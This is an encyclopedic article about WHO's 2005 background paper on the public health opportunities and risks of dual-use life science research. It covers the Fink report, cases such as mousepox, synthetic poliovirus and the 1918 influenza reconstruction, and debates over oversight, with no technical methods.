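# The WHO report "Life Science Research: Opportunities and Risks for Public Health" (2005)

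## What the report is and why WHO wrote it

*Life Science Research: Opportunities and Risks for Public Health* is a background paper that the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, published in 2005. It covers research on living things, from genetics to the computer analysis of biological data, and how that research can affect people's health. Knowledge that leads to a vaccine may also help someone spread disease on purpose. By 2005 governments, journals and academies of science were discussing what to do about this risk, and WHO wanted people who work in public health to join the discussion.

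The paper's subtitle, "Mapping the issues", is a fair description. The paper is not binding, and it sets no rules for laboratories or standards for countries. *Implications of Life Sciences R&D for Global Health Security*, a project summary on the website of CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, gives the purpose as raising awareness among WHO's Member States. According to the summary, any later product "may ultimately take the form of guidance or an evaluative framework". The 2005 paper is staff work that came before any decision, so it is not WHO policy, which Member States make by resolution in the World Health Assembly.

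Tuerlings, Cosivi and colleagues (*Life science research*) showed the report's table of contents in slides to an American advisory board in March 2006. The report begins with an introduction and a chapter of working definitions, then reviews genetic engineering, genomics and proteomics (the study of whole genomes and of the proteins they encode), bioinformatics, and some related techniques. One chapter then covers opportunities and risks for public health, and another covers misuse. The misuse chapter has one part on monitoring the risks "by research" and another on monitoring as a responsibility of individuals and scientists. No chapter heading mentions law or regulation. This account of the report's contents is based on those slides and on the passages quoted in *Oversight of Science* (2008) by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the secretariat of the Biological Weapons Convention, the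 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons.

### Biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and dual-use research

People often run these terms together, and the paper's subject is hard to follow without separating them.

WHO's 2004 *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* defines biosafety as the principles, technologies and practices that prevent unintentional exposure to pathogens or their accidental release. *Enhancing bio-security*, by Roffey and Kuhlau in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports this definition and describes an accident in Boston in 2004. Scientists there worked with live tularaemia bacteria, thinking they had a harmless vaccine strain, and noticed the mistake when they came down with what looked like influenza.

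Laboratory biosecurity is about people who mean harm, or who might let such people in. In a 2005 draft, WHO described it as the institutional and personal measures that prevent unauthorised access to valuable biological materials, and their loss, theft, misuse, diversion or intentional release. These materials include vaccine strains and culture collections as well as dangerous germs. A locked door may serve both biosafety and biosecurity, but the two require different judgements about risk. Roffey and Kuhlau point out that a microbe's security risk need not match its biosafety level, and that most microbes would pose very little security risk.

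The report could probably offer no more than a chapter of "working" definitions, because key terms had no agreed meaning when WHO's staff wrote it. Australians and New Zealanders used "biosecurity" to mean keeping foreign pests off their farms, and Russian had a single word for both safety and security. WHO's own guidance on laboratory biosecurity was in its ninth draft.

Dual-use research poses a different problem, because the danger lies in what scientists learn. The charter of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, defines it as biological research "with legitimate scientific purpose" that someone may misuse to threaten public health or national security. A laboratory that contains every germ and accounts for every vial can still publish a method that someone else could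 use to cause harm. WHO staff members Cosivi and Tuerlings (2007) wrote in *Life science research and global health security* that the project covered skills and tacit knowledge as well as physical products.

The definition's obvious weakness is that a great deal of biology fits it. Ten years later, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) concluded in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the label had failed in its main purpose, which was to identify the research that needs extra scrutiny.

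### The anthrax letters and the Fink report

In 2001, soon after the attacks of 11 September, someone sent letters containing dried anthrax spores through the US mail. Roffey and Kuhlau report that 22 people fell ill and five of them died. They describe the effect on health as relatively modest, but the social disruption and economic damage as enormous.

The letters also drew attention to how research might contribute to future attacks, according to *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, an article on data management in the life sciences. Governments, led by the United States, began to ask whether information from beneficial work could also be used for destructive purposes. A few published experiments, including ones on mousepox and poliovirus, increased this concern. The article also discusses some scholars' argument that dual use had moved from normal politics into emergency politics, where governments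 act fast and skip the usual democratic procedures.

This was awkward for a health agency because security ministries were leading the debate, and money could go to them. Roffey and Kuhlau complain that in the United States the word "biosecurity" had become a way to justify more spending on biodefence at the expense of public health research. Whether or not that was a fair account of American budgets, WHO had reason to fear such a shift if health officials took no part in the debate.

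The most influential response from scientists also came from the United States. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, set up a committee chaired by Gerald Fink, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The committee met between April 2002 and January 2003. The Congressional Research Service summarized its task as finding ways to reduce the threat of biological attack without hindering the life sciences. The committee's report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), is usually called the Fink report. Imperiale and Casadevall credit it with introducing the phrase "dual use dilemma".

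The Fink committee tried to make the problem manageable by naming seven kinds of experiment that ought to cause concern. The Implementation Support Unit reproduces the list. It covers work that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- give a microbe resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen spread more easily
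- change the range of hosts that a pathogen infects
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- enable someone to turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

A list like this greatly reduces the amount of research that needs scrutiny, but the hardest decisions still require judgement, since a scientist who wants to know whether a vaccine will remain effective may have to do some of the things on it. The committee called for international measures to accompany the American ones because biological research takes place in many countries. As an American body, it could only recommend such measures. WHO was in a better position to start an international discussion because nearly every country is a member.

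Other organizations were also addressing the risks of life science research. The Implementation Support Unit recounts that in February 2003, 32 journal editors and authors' groups agreed that the possible harm from publishing a paper may sometimes outweigh the benefit, and that journals should think about how to review such papers. In November 2005, a network of science academies issued a statement on biosecurity, which 68 academies supported. According to the CISSM summary, WHO was only one of many bodies that could raise awareness. WHO could add a public health perspective, which meant judging both the research and any controls on it by their effect on people's health.

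### WHO's own grounds for acting

When WHO's staff explained the project in 2006, they pointed to three earlier texts as well as the anthrax letters.

The oldest basis for WHO's claim to speak on the risks of life science research is resolution WHA20.54, which the World Health Assembly adopted in 1967, five years before the Biological Weapons Convention. It declared that scientific achievements, especially in medicine and biology, should be used only for the good of mankind and "never to do it any harm". The resolution does not help anyone decide which experiments to worry about, and people on every side of the later debate could agree with it.

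*Genomics and World Health*, a 2002 report by WHO's Advisory Committee on Health Research, dealt more directly with laboratory research. The committee was mainly interested in what the study of genomes could do for medicine, and how soon, but it also called the possible misuse of genomics for biological warfare a matter "of particular importance". In the passages that Tuerlings and colleagues quote, the committee wanted biomedical researchers to take "a much more proactive role in controlling the hazards" of such misuse, to examine the balance of risk and benefit in some of their genetic engineering procedures, and to make sure that they contained and monitored their work adequately. It gave these duties to researchers themselves, which connects fairly directly to the 2005 paper's section on the responsibility of individuals and scientists.

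The third text is resolution WHA55.16, which the Assembly passed on 18 May 2002, the spring after the anthrax letters. Its title covers natural outbreaks, accidental releases and deliberate attacks, including those involving chemical and radioactive material. Roffey and Kuhlau report that WHO expressed serious concern about deliberate attacks on civilians, including through food, and that the resolution asked the director-general to help countries, particularly developing ones, strengthen their national response systems. According to the CISSM summary, the policy behind this was that strengthening public health infrastructure and research on naturally occurring disease is among the most effective ways to prepare for a deliberate epidemic.

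A practical argument for that policy is that when the first patients arrive, doctors usually cannot tell whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and they need the same surveillance, laboratories and hospital beds in each case. Money spent on these is therefore useful even if no attack comes. WHO had plenty of experience with such events. Cosivi's *Implications of Life Sciences R&D for Global Health Security* reports that WHO verified 949 events between January 2001 and December 2005 that met the criteria for a public health emergency of international concern. Cosivi, who led WHO's work on preparedness for deliberate epidemics, described deliberate use as a risk of low probability and high consequence. He also noted that the Biological Weapons Convention provides for assistance to a country under attack, but that no organisation stood ready to give it.

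Good surveillance helps much more once people are ill than beforehand, though. It catches an epidemic early and limits the damage, but it is little help in deciding whether a laboratory should do a certain experiment or a journal should publish the result. With the 2005 project, WHO began to address these earlier decisions, where it had less experience and where poorly chosen preventive measures could damage the health research its own policy relied on.

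Tuerlings and colleagues gave several reasons for a public health perspective. Research can bring both benefits and risks to health, and controls on the risks could hold back further development. Public confidence in science has to stay strong, and policymakers need sound scientific advice. The last reason was more specific to WHO, whose Member States differed widely in their knowledge of the subject and experience with it. A country with no advisory board and no national academy working on dual use could at least start from the report's overview of the issues.

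### How WHO prepared the paper

WHO issued the paper in its own name. The people most visibly connected with it are E. Tuerlings, O. Cosivi, M. Chu, N. Previsani and C. Roth, who signed the 2006 slides. They presumably did much of the work on the paper, but signing the slides doesn't establish that they wrote it. All five belonged to WHO's Department of Epidemic and Pandemic Alert and Response, which deals with outbreaks. Their audience was the NSABB, which met on 30 March 2006 at the National Institutes of Health in Bethesda, according to the NSABB's *Meeting Agenda* (2006).

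Tuerlings and colleagues describe an in-house network in which the outbreak department worked with three other members. One was the department for ethics, trade, human rights and health law. Another was the department for research policy, which brought in the Advisory Committee on Health Research. That committee had earlier written *Genomics and World Health*. The third was the Special Programme for Research and Training in Tropical Diseases, which focuses on research into illnesses of poor countries. With these members, the project was unlikely to treat dual use as a matter only for security specialists.

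The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private foundation in New York, paid for this first phase, which produced the paper, and is the only funder named for it. Cosivi also thanked the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the governments of Australia, Canada, Italy, Switzerland and the United States, but his thanks covered WHO's wider work with its partners.

That phase also produced an international network of individuals and institutions, which Tuerlings and colleagues list alongside the paper as a result. They name no outside person or body that WHO consulted before publication, and the only participants they identify are WHO's own units and its advisory committee. Members of the network may still have reviewed the paper in draft.

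WHO consulted more widely after the paper came out. Cosivi's slides show the paper already on the web and a second phase just starting, with a study group, a web platform for comments and a series of regional workshops. He also invited his listeners to send their views. Tuerlings (2010), in *Responsible life science research for global health security*, dates the scientific working group to 2006, the online consultation to June–September 2007, and the regional workshop in Thailand to December 2007. The recommendations from those meetings are therefore not findings of the 2005 paper, though they belong to the same project.

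## The benefits and risks the report finds in research

The third chapter of the 2005 report reviews selected research techniques "and their associated risks", and the fourth covers public health. The table of contents that Tuerlings and colleagues showed puts the techniques in four groups but gives no examples, so the hopes and fears described below come from other writers on the same subjects, some writing after 2005.

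### Four groups of techniques

Genetic engineering means changing an organism's genes directly, often by moving a gene from one species to another. People expected it to lead to better vaccines. For example, a manufacturer can put a single gene from a germ into harmless yeast and use the protein the yeast makes as a vaccine, so nobody has to inject the germ itself. Scientists call such vaccines recombinant. *How 10 top new technologies will help world reach globally-agreed goals*, from innovations-report, includes them among the most promising technologies for health in developing countries, because they should be safer and cheaper than older vaccines.

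The fear was that someone could use the same methods to make a germ more dangerous. Most of the experiments on the Fink committee's list involve changes that genetic engineering could make. Selgelid (2009), in *Governance of dual-use research*, quotes a 2003 CIA paper which warned that engineered agents "could be worse than any disease known to man". That warning is about what might be possible, not how likely such an attack is. WHO's staff thought the probability was low, though of the four groups, Tuerlings and colleagues named only genetic engineering on their slide about deliberate use.

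The next group covers genomics, proteomics and functional genomics, the study of what genes do. In 2002 WHO's Advisory Committee on Health Research looked to genome research for progress against malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS, and eventually against cancer, heart disease and diabetes. Better diagnostic tests, which detect a germ's DNA or proteins in a patient's blood or tissues, were likely to come sooner. According to innovations-report, some genomic methods had become cheap enough to start replacing slower ones in poorer countries.

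Knowing how a germ causes disease can also help someone make the germ more harmful. Selgelid describes a 2002 study of a protein that the smallpox virus uses to defeat the human immune system. The findings might help scientists develop protective medicines, but they might also suggest how to make a related virus more harmful. A paper that the United Nations circulated for a 2011 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention warns that research on genetic susceptibility to disease could lead to weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. This danger is far more speculative, because people within any ethnic group differ genetically, and such a weapon would need a genetic difference shared by nearly everyone in the target group and almost no one outside it.

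Bioinformatics is the use of computers to store, search and compare biological data. Genomics depends on it, since researchers can now study tens of thousands of genes at once. The benefits grow when laboratories share their data. *Between Scylla and Charybdis* reports that the public laboratories in the Human Genome Project agreed to put every stretch of sequence longer than 1,000 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) on an open website within 24 hours. But someone planning harm can download the same data, and the people who run an open database cannot tell why a visitor wants a sequence.

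Much of the dual-use debate overlooked this problem. According to *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, the influential American reports directed attention to articles in peer-reviewed journals and away from raw data and databases. Scientists' duties towards unpublished sequence data remain unclear. WHO's staff therefore did well to give bioinformatics its own heading. A similar worry now extends to patients' data. *Consent and its discontents*, an article about the British health database UK Biobank, argues that some uses of its data may look acceptable at first but later turn out to have an objectionable second use.

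The last heading, "related techniques", could cover many methods, including DNA synthesis and targeted drug delivery, which other policy documents discuss. In DNA synthesis, scientists make DNA chemically from a written sequence. This helps them study viruses and protect people against them, but it might also let hostile groups make a virus they could not otherwise obtain. Targeted delivery gets a medicine to the part of the body that needs it, for instance as an inhaled spray. The United Nations paper warns that the same technology could make it easier to spread pathogens.

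The report's discussion of public health considers who benefits from research and who is exposed to its risks. Slides that Cosivi and Tuerlings showed in 2007 refer to the "10/90 gap", the estimate that only about 10% of the world's spending on health research goes to the problems that cause 90% of its disease. Promising techniques may therefore do little for the people who most need them. Cosivi and Tuerlings presented risk as a combination of likelihood and consequences, and their examples of what was at risk included researchers, the community, the environment, the economy and research itself.

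All four groups are far too broad for anyone to review every project in them. The harder task is to pick out the experiments that need attention, and a few well-known cases show why people disagreed about how to do it.

### Mousepox, poliovirus and influenza

In 2001 Australian researchers published an experiment in which they had altered the mousepox virus, hoping it would sterilise mice, which are serious pests in Australia. To their surprise, the altered virus killed the mice instead. *Dual-use decision making* reports that it killed all the vaccinated mice and 60 per cent of those with a genetic resistance to the disease.

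Mousepox is related to smallpox, and vaccination was then the only defence against smallpox. Critics feared that a similar change to the smallpox virus might make it resistant to the vaccine. In *Dual Use Biotechnology Research*, Harris calls the experiment perhaps the most famous example of research with destructive potential, and the one that first alerted some scientists and policymakers to the problem.

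According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the researchers had pointed out that the work might create a lethal virus, but thought it unlikely because earlier test mice had been genetically resistant. The two committees that reviewed the project raised no concerns beyond routine containment. They seem to have checked whether the experiment was safe to do, but not what a hostile reader might learn from it.

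Two of the researchers, Jackson and Ramshaw, consulted the smallpox experts Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress the results. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the Australian government thought publication was safer mainly because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen. This is a good argument for warning virologists of the danger, but a weaker one for publishing the full method, which some critics wanted the journal to leave out. The scientists and editors replied that others need the method to check the result.

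In 2002, researchers at the State University of New York at Stony Brook set out to build poliovirus from manufactured DNA and succeeded, using a genetic sequence that was already on the internet. The virus paralysed and killed mice. Critics were alarmed because similar techniques might one day be used to make smallpox or Ebola, which are much harder to obtain. Polio itself was a lesser worry because a vaccine existed and the natural virus was still circulating in some countries.

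According to Selgelid, the researchers said they made the virus "to send a warning" that terrorists might not need a natural one. Critics answered that such papers also give terrorists instructions. Whoever was right about publication, a review before the work began would have been more likely to identify the risk here than with mousepox, because the researchers knew from the start what they intended to make.

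In October 2005 scientists used related methods to reconstruct the influenza virus of 1918–19, which had killed between 20 and 100 million people. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) recounts that some scientists thought it irresponsible to re-create an extinct and devastating virus. Supporters expected the work to help with drugs and vaccines against a future pandemic. The NSABB, the American advisory board, reviewed the paper and voted unanimously for publication. The journal's editor-in-chief later wrote that he would have published it regardless.

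The table of contents of WHO's report lists none of these experiments. In December 2007, after the report came out, Cosivi and Tuerlings used poliovirus and the 1918 virus as examples of research that had caused concern.

### The SARS laboratory infections

The reconstructed influenza virus could also harm people if it escaped by accident. Recent laboratory accidents with the virus that causes SARS, a severe respiratory disease that spread internationally in 2003, had shown how easily that could happen. Tuerlings and colleagues list accidents in Singapore and Taiwan in 2003 and in China in 2004. The Chinese infections spread to people outside the laboratory, and one person died.

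The accidents were failures of biosafety. Nobody involved meant any harm, and no published method played a part. Better training, better containment and quick checks on laboratory workers who fall ill would help prevent a repetition, but screening journal articles would not. SARS research was still justified, since doctors needed tests, treatments and a vaccine for a new disease. But the accidents showed that useful research can endanger the public even when everyone with access to the virus is trustworthy.

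WHO's staff presented accidents and deliberate use as separate problems, on consecutive slides, but public debate often mixed them. Imperiale and Casadevall observe that the focus of that debate moved from biosecurity to biosafety over the following decade, and they conclude that "dual use research of concern" had become too narrow a concept. It did not clearly cover dangerous laboratory accidents involving well-meaning researchers.

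### Where to draw the line

The concept is also too broad. Almost any useful result has some conceivable harmful use, and Imperiale and Casadevall compare research to a kitchen knife and to a car, which someone can fill with explosives. They consider the official definition reasonably precise, but people still disagree about which experiments meet it because they have to judge risks and benefits that nobody can measure well. The value of basic research may not appear for many years, and a laboratory's past accidents may be a poor guide to its present safety if it has since improved its practices.

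Judging the danger of an experiment can require facts from outside it. Selgelid points out that a terrorist could apply the mousepox technique to smallpox only with access to the smallpox virus. The danger therefore depended partly on whether any virus had leaked from alleged Soviet weapons stocks. That information is secret, if anyone has it at all, and neither the researchers nor a journal editor could have looked it up.

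Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, argue more generally that danger depends on context. Defending people against a weapon takes much of the same knowledge as building one, so a policy that classifies research as safe or dangerous without considering the circumstances is unlikely to work well. Even a reviewer using the Fink committee's list might not have flagged the mousepox experiment. The researchers did not set out to defeat a vaccine, so the reviewer would have had to take an unlikely outcome seriously.

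Differing definitions of dual-use research were still among the difficulties WHO discussed with journal publishers and editors in September 2025, according to WHO's meeting report, *Governance of dual-use research*.

### Materials, knowledge and skill

Governments have the most experience with controlling materials. They can restrict exports and place legal duties on people who work with dangerous germs. Marris and colleagues describe this as the older approach to dual use, and see the Fink report as shifting concern towards research itself.

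Controls on materials work best when a germ is rare and hard to make. Smallpox is the clearest example, because the disease no longer occurs in nature and only two laboratories officially hold the virus. As long as those stocks were secure and no others existed, a reader of the mousepox paper could not apply it to smallpox. But the poliovirus experiment suggested that someone with a genetic sequence and enough skill might not need a stock of virus. Lists of dangerous germs can also go out of date. A committee of the US National Academies expected the most obvious threats to change as advanced research spread around the world.

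Knowledge is harder to control than physical samples. A laboratory can discover that a vial is missing, but copying a method leaves nothing missing, and a journal cannot recall an article that thousands of people have read. Any control has to come before publication, or before the experiment itself, when people know least about what the work will show.

Practical skill spreads slowly because scientists gain it by working alongside others and cannot get it from journal articles alone. Marris and colleagues stress the importance of this tacit knowledge. They cite research on the weapons programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq, where each stage from research to production needed different experts who could work together. If they are right, a published paper gives an attacker much less help than the critics of the mousepox and poliovirus studies thought.

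Selgelid is more worried. He writes that biological weapons are relatively easy and cheap to produce compared with nuclear ones, and that information on making them is readily available. Being easier to make than nuclear weapons does not make them easy to make, however, and the history that Marris and colleagues cite is evidence against his view. That evidence is limited because it comes from past state programmes, while synthetic biologists openly aim to make biology easier to engineer. Marris and colleagues themselves quote a paper in which the secretariat of the Biological Weapons Convention wrote that kits and other resources were already helping less skilled people do work that once took considerable expertise. A government that relies on attackers lacking skill would have to keep checking how scarce that skill is.

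## The report's case for caution about controls

WHO's case for caution rests on the point that a rule that delays a vaccine can lead to deaths, even if the people who wrote it were trying to prevent an attack. In a passage of the 2005 report quoted by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, WHO wrote that mechanisms for controlling the risk of misuse "could hinder the development of a science". Tuerlings and colleagues gave the same concern in March 2006 as one reason for a public health perspective, along with public trust and countries' unequal experience. Their slides added that controls can hold back work on defences against a biological attack, and that vetting papers or classifying results can damage the way scientists share knowledge. They therefore argued that public health bodies should take part in designing any controls.

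The report's case for caution still allows for controls. WHO's staff objected to "poorly designed" ones, and the report itself called for a form of international monitoring.

### What controls could cost

Tuerlings and colleagues warned that too much regulation could stifle research and the development of countermeasures (the vaccines, drugs and tests that protect people against dangerous germs). Making a better anthrax vaccine, for example, usually requires working with anthrax, so the strictest rules tend to fall on the laboratories that a country would most need after an attack. The slides also list the expense of controls and the risk that some areas of medicine would become less attractive. A young scientist may well choose to study a germ that involves less paperwork, for instance.

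The slides contain no measurements of these effects. In *Dual-Use Research Debates and Public Health* (2014), Suk, Bartels and colleagues at the European Union's disease control agency cite a study of two American anti-terrorism laws to support the view that tighter regulation can raise barriers and costs for research on listed germs. WHO's worry was therefore reasonable, but they say only that this may happen in some instances, and how much useful work a given rule would prevent remains unclear.

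Controls could also disrupt routine work on disease. According to Cosivi, laboratories in WHO's influenza surveillance handle about 175,000 to 220,000 samples a year, obtain virus from 15,000 to 40,000 of them, and study 2,000 to 10,000 of those viruses in detail. A rule that delayed shipments of virus between countries would soon interfere with this work.

Suk and colleagues agree that preventing research can do harm, as promoting it can, but they are wary of how people use this argument. Speakers in dual-use debates often cite benefits to public health without consulting anyone who works in the field. Optimistic promises help scientists win funding and avoid regulation, and turning an advanced result into a usable product can take years or decades. When researchers made H5N1 bird flu more transmissible in the laboratory, supporters called such studies essential for pandemic preparedness,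 while several prominent scientists thought the benefits were overstated. This matters for WHO's argument because a control harms health only to the extent that the research it delays would have improved it. Anyone who counts distant benefits in full but dismisses distant risks as speculation will conclude that almost every control does more harm than good.

WHO's staff also feared that vetting publications and classifying results would "distort the fundamental mechanisms" by which scientists spread knowledge, and would reduce the quality and quantity of health research. If a journal removes the method from a paper, other scientists cannot repeat the experiment, so mistakes last longer. Classification restricts access further, to people with security clearance, who are unlikely to include a doctor facing an outbreak in a poor country.

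Nuclear physics is the usual comparison. Selgelid recounts that the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep discoveries about the chain reaction secret, but others made and published similar discoveries anyway. Governments have commonly censored nuclear science since the Second World War, whereas biologists have traditionally shared their findings openly. Satyanarayana (2011), in *Dual dual-use research of concern*, quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, as saying that secrecy "strikes at the very root of what science is". This may be too strong, since physics survived a good deal of secrecy. Medicine probably has more to lose from secrecy than physics did, though, because vaccine developers in many countries need to know what makes a virus dangerous, whereas bomb design has little medical use.

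Elias Zerhouni, director of the U.S. National Institutes of Health, saw the same conflict. According to the minutes of the first meeting of the NSABB (2005), he told the board that it would have to weigh biosecurity against the free flow of useful information, and that this was a new problem for the life sciences.

### Public trust and unequal experience

In the report, WHO asked for "improved communication and openness" about uncertainty and risk to keep the public's confidence. Concern for public trust is a good reason to discuss controls openly, whether they turn out to be strict or light, but it is a weaker reason to oppose them. Secret censorship could make people suspicious of science, and so could an epidemic that began in a laboratory or an attack that used a published method.

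Leaving the matter to scientists does not guarantee trust either. The Implementation Support Unit describes how synthetic biologists tried to adopt voluntary measures against misuse of their field. Activist organisations derailed the attempt, complaining that the discussions, although public, excluded people.

WHO's point about unequal experience is easier to accept. A government with no specialists may have no rules, or may copy rules that another country wrote for very different laboratories. Such governments may also prefer to hear about the problem from a health agency. Taylor (2006), speaking for the International Council for the Life Sciences at the same American meeting as WHO's staff, reported some mistrust of organisations that approached the issue from a biological weapons perspective. He thought it mattered whether a country's first contact was its health ministry, a scientific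 society or a company. WHO's reasons for involvement had hardly changed by October 2010, when its slides for a workshop at CISSM (2010) again listed health, public confidence and uneven information.

The last step in the argument is that health bodies should help design controls. In the project summary, Cosivi supports this by noting that poorly designed measures affect public health whether or not they reduce misuse. That gives health officials a good claim to take part, but it doesn't establish how strict the controls should be. WHO also wouldn't be neutral, since the summary defines its role as safeguarding the health benefits of research. Suk and colleagues warn that health organisations often join the debate only after scientists have finished a worrying experiment, and then risk looking like partisan supporters of it. They recommend that health bodies join before the research starts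 and work more closely with security experts.

### Monitoring by research and by scientists

The first part of the report's chapter on misuse is headed "Monitoring the risks by research". This most naturally means studying the risks themselves: which techniques someone could misuse, how much skill that would take, and how the answers change as methods spread.

Such studies could correct a weakness in the debate. Suk and colleagues point out that people who assess dual-use research often know little about the intentions and abilities of would-be attackers. They may block valuable work if they overestimate those abilities, or let dangerous work through if they underestimate them. Scientists, health officials and intelligence agencies could address this by sharing what they know, though Suk and colleagues admit that this has not always happened. However, a careful study of what stops attackers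 from making a weapon could also show them which problem to solve next.

The other part of the chapter treats monitoring as "a responsibility of individuals and scientists". The science academies' statement of November 2005 illustrates what such a duty might involve. According to the academies, scientists have an obligation to do no harm and should always consider the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of their work. Those who supervise research or evaluate papers should hold others to the same principles. Three British research funders similarly urged scientists to develop self-governance, partly to prevent unnecessary obstruction of responsible research.

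Scientists can exercise individual responsibility early because they know about a project before anyone else does. But it is unclear which harms count as "foreseeable". The mousepox researchers, for example, had considered that they might create a lethal virus but judged it unlikely.

Selgelid, an ethicist at the Australian National University, doubts that scientists should make the final decision, at least about what to publish. They generally have no training in security, and governments keep some of the relevant facts secret from them. Their careers depend on publishing, so they have a personal interest in the decision. He also expects people who do science for a living to value scientific progress more than security. In the United States, he notes, journals sent papers to the NSABB voluntarily and could ignore its advice.

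Selgelid is nearly as critical of the alternative, government censorship. He argues that security officials are likely to be biased towards security and may not understand the scientific importance of a paper they want to suppress. Censorship would also reduce academic freedom, might slow science, and could become another restriction of liberty in the name of the "war on terrorism". He concludes that neither science nor security should have absolute priority.

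The Implementation Support Unit gives a practical defence of self-governance. Governments can introduce rules quickly and punish people who break them, but the rules may not keep up with a fast-moving field, and scientists may not support them. Persuading a profession to change its habits takes longer and may fail, but if it works, the system adapts more easily and every scientist helps to enforce it. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to leave everything to government, but it does little to answer Selgelid's point about expertise. Training would help, but the Unit lists a lack of money for it among the unsolved problems, and no course can give scientists access to classified intelligence.

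A mixed review, in which scientists judge the value of the work and security specialists judge the threat, seems the most sensible response. Each group could also correct for the other's bias. But such a review would be easier to arrange within one government than internationally, because states are unlikely to share their intelligence on biological weapons with every member of WHO.

### The 949 disease events

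Tuerlings and colleagues opened their talk by citing the 949 events that WHO verified from 2001 to 2005, about one every two days. Each met the criteria for a public health emergency of international concern, WHO's term for an event that may spread across borders and require an international response.

The number helps explain why WHO gave ordinary disease so much weight. Health services dealt with outbreaks constantly and relied on research for their tests, drugs and vaccines. A control that slowed that research would affect patients fairly soon, while the attack it was meant to prevent might never come. WHO's Member States had already put much of their effort into general preparedness with resolution WHA55.16.

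However, a count of events gives a small outbreak the same weight as a catastrophe. The slides do not divide the 949 events by cause or give the number of deaths. Five years is also too short to reveal much about rare disasters. If, for illustration, an engineered epidemic had a one in 100 chance of happening in any year, a five-year record would contain no such epidemic about 95 per cent of the time.

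The possible size of the harm matters just as much. If an engineered epidemic killed 20 million people, the low end of the estimates for the 1918–19 influenza, and had that same one in 100 chance of happening each year, the average would be 200,000 deaths a year. That would justify some very expensive precautions. If the chance were one in 10,000, the average would be 2,000. Nobody knows the real probability, and it can't be estimated from the 949 events.

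WHO could reply that the 1918 virus came from nature, so preparing for natural disease also protects people against some of the largest disasters. A committee reviewing an experiment would still need to know how much danger the experiment would add.

### How a 2008 Convention paper used the report

On 14 July 2008 the Implementation Support Unit issued a paper on the oversight of science for a meeting of experts on the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva that August. The paper gave six common reasons for oversight and quoted WHO's 2005 report in support of two. One was that efforts to reduce risk should be proportionate and not unduly restrict peaceful science. The other was the need to prevent any further loss of public confidence in the life sciences.

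The word "proportionate" is the Unit's own. In the sentence it quotes, WHO says only that controls could hinder science, which could equally support having fewer of them. The Unit took this as a reason for well-designed oversight, arguing that oversight can help science develop as well as restrict it. That seems a fair reading, since WHO wanted better controls and not simply weaker ones. However, the paper was a background document by the Convention's secretariat, so it does not show that governments agreed with WHO.

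The Unit also cited the report for the view that regulating all biological resources is neither practical nor desirable. Ideally, most research would need little or no oversight, and a few high-risk activities would receive much more. The paper's clearest example is a system from CISSM that sorts research by level of concern. Making a germ outside the official list more virulent is of "potential concern", while making a listed germ resistant to a vaccine is of "extreme concern". Inserting a host animal's genes into a relative of a listed germ is of "moderate concern", a category that would probably have covered the mousepox experiment. But CISSM published these categories in 2007, when that experiment was already well known in the field, and they may not cover the next unexpected result.

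The WHO report's most ambitious proposal, which also appears in the 2008 paper, was for "some form of international monitoring system". This was partly to make national measures effective, because strict rules in one country add little safety if the same experiment can go ahead in another. WHO also wanted to reduce the risk that one country, acting alone, would hinder biomedical research in others. This could happen if a country with many leading laboratories suddenly stopped sharing germs or results with foreign colleagues.

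### The questions WHO left open

Tuerlings and colleagues ended by asking whether existing measures were adequate or the world needed new ones, whether rules could manage the risks without reducing the benefits, and whether it was realistic to expect consistency among the many suggested controls.

The evidence suggests that existing measures are inadequate. Voluntary review depends on someone recognising a problem and choosing to report it, and Imperiale and Casadevall found a decade after the report that the dual-use label still did not identify the research that needed extra scrutiny. This does not establish that any particular new rule would work better.

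WHO had no formula for managing risks without losing benefits. In December 2007 Cosivi and Tuerlings showed a grid with ethics, research policy, and laboratory safety and security along one side, and levels of action from international bodies to individual scientists along the other. They left the boxes empty and advised countries to "find the right mix of policies".

Consistency between countries has proved especially difficult. The NSABB suggested a common tool-kit of guidance and standards that countries could use to build their own systems. According to Brickley's *Science police needed?*, John Steinbruner, an arms control expert at the University of Maryland, went much further and proposed an international body of scientists and public representatives with the power to authorise the most dangerous research. Scientists usually reacted badly. Such a body could make countries follow the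 same rules, but it could also impose badly designed controls everywhere, which is the harm WHO feared.

It was also unclear who would run such a system. The *Summary, Dual-Use Issues Roundtable* (2007) lists WHO, the United Nations, UNESCO, Interpol and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as bodies that might have a role. They had varying experience of working with scientists, on security and with one another. *Antipodal Biosecurity?*, a 2014 comparison of American and Australian oversight, rejects WHO as leader, arguing that it had followed its Member States on dual use and lacked both the resources and the will to govern research, so states had to act on their own. WHO could not force a country to change its laws. But if each state acts alone, mismatched national rules remain a problem, which scientists are still trying to solve. *Measures to strengthen international biosafety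 and biosecurity practices* (2026), from the European biosafety association EBSA, describes a March 2026 article in which 20 co-authors again called for stronger international practices.

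## From the 2005 report to later WHO guidance

In 2005 WHO favoured some form of international monitoring. By 2010 the most practical tool its project offered was a self-assessment questionnaire for laboratories. The change was gradual, and for a while in 2007 WHO staff considered something much closer to regulation.

### The working group and the consultations

A scientific working group met in 2006 and turned the paper's map of issues into a list of tasks. Cosivi and Tuerlings give its five areas for action:

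- education and training
- preparedness for a possible major outbreak
- methods for assessing risk
- engagement with everyone in the life science community, and guidelines for oversight
- stronger capacity in countries, including in ethics, clinical practice, laboratories and research

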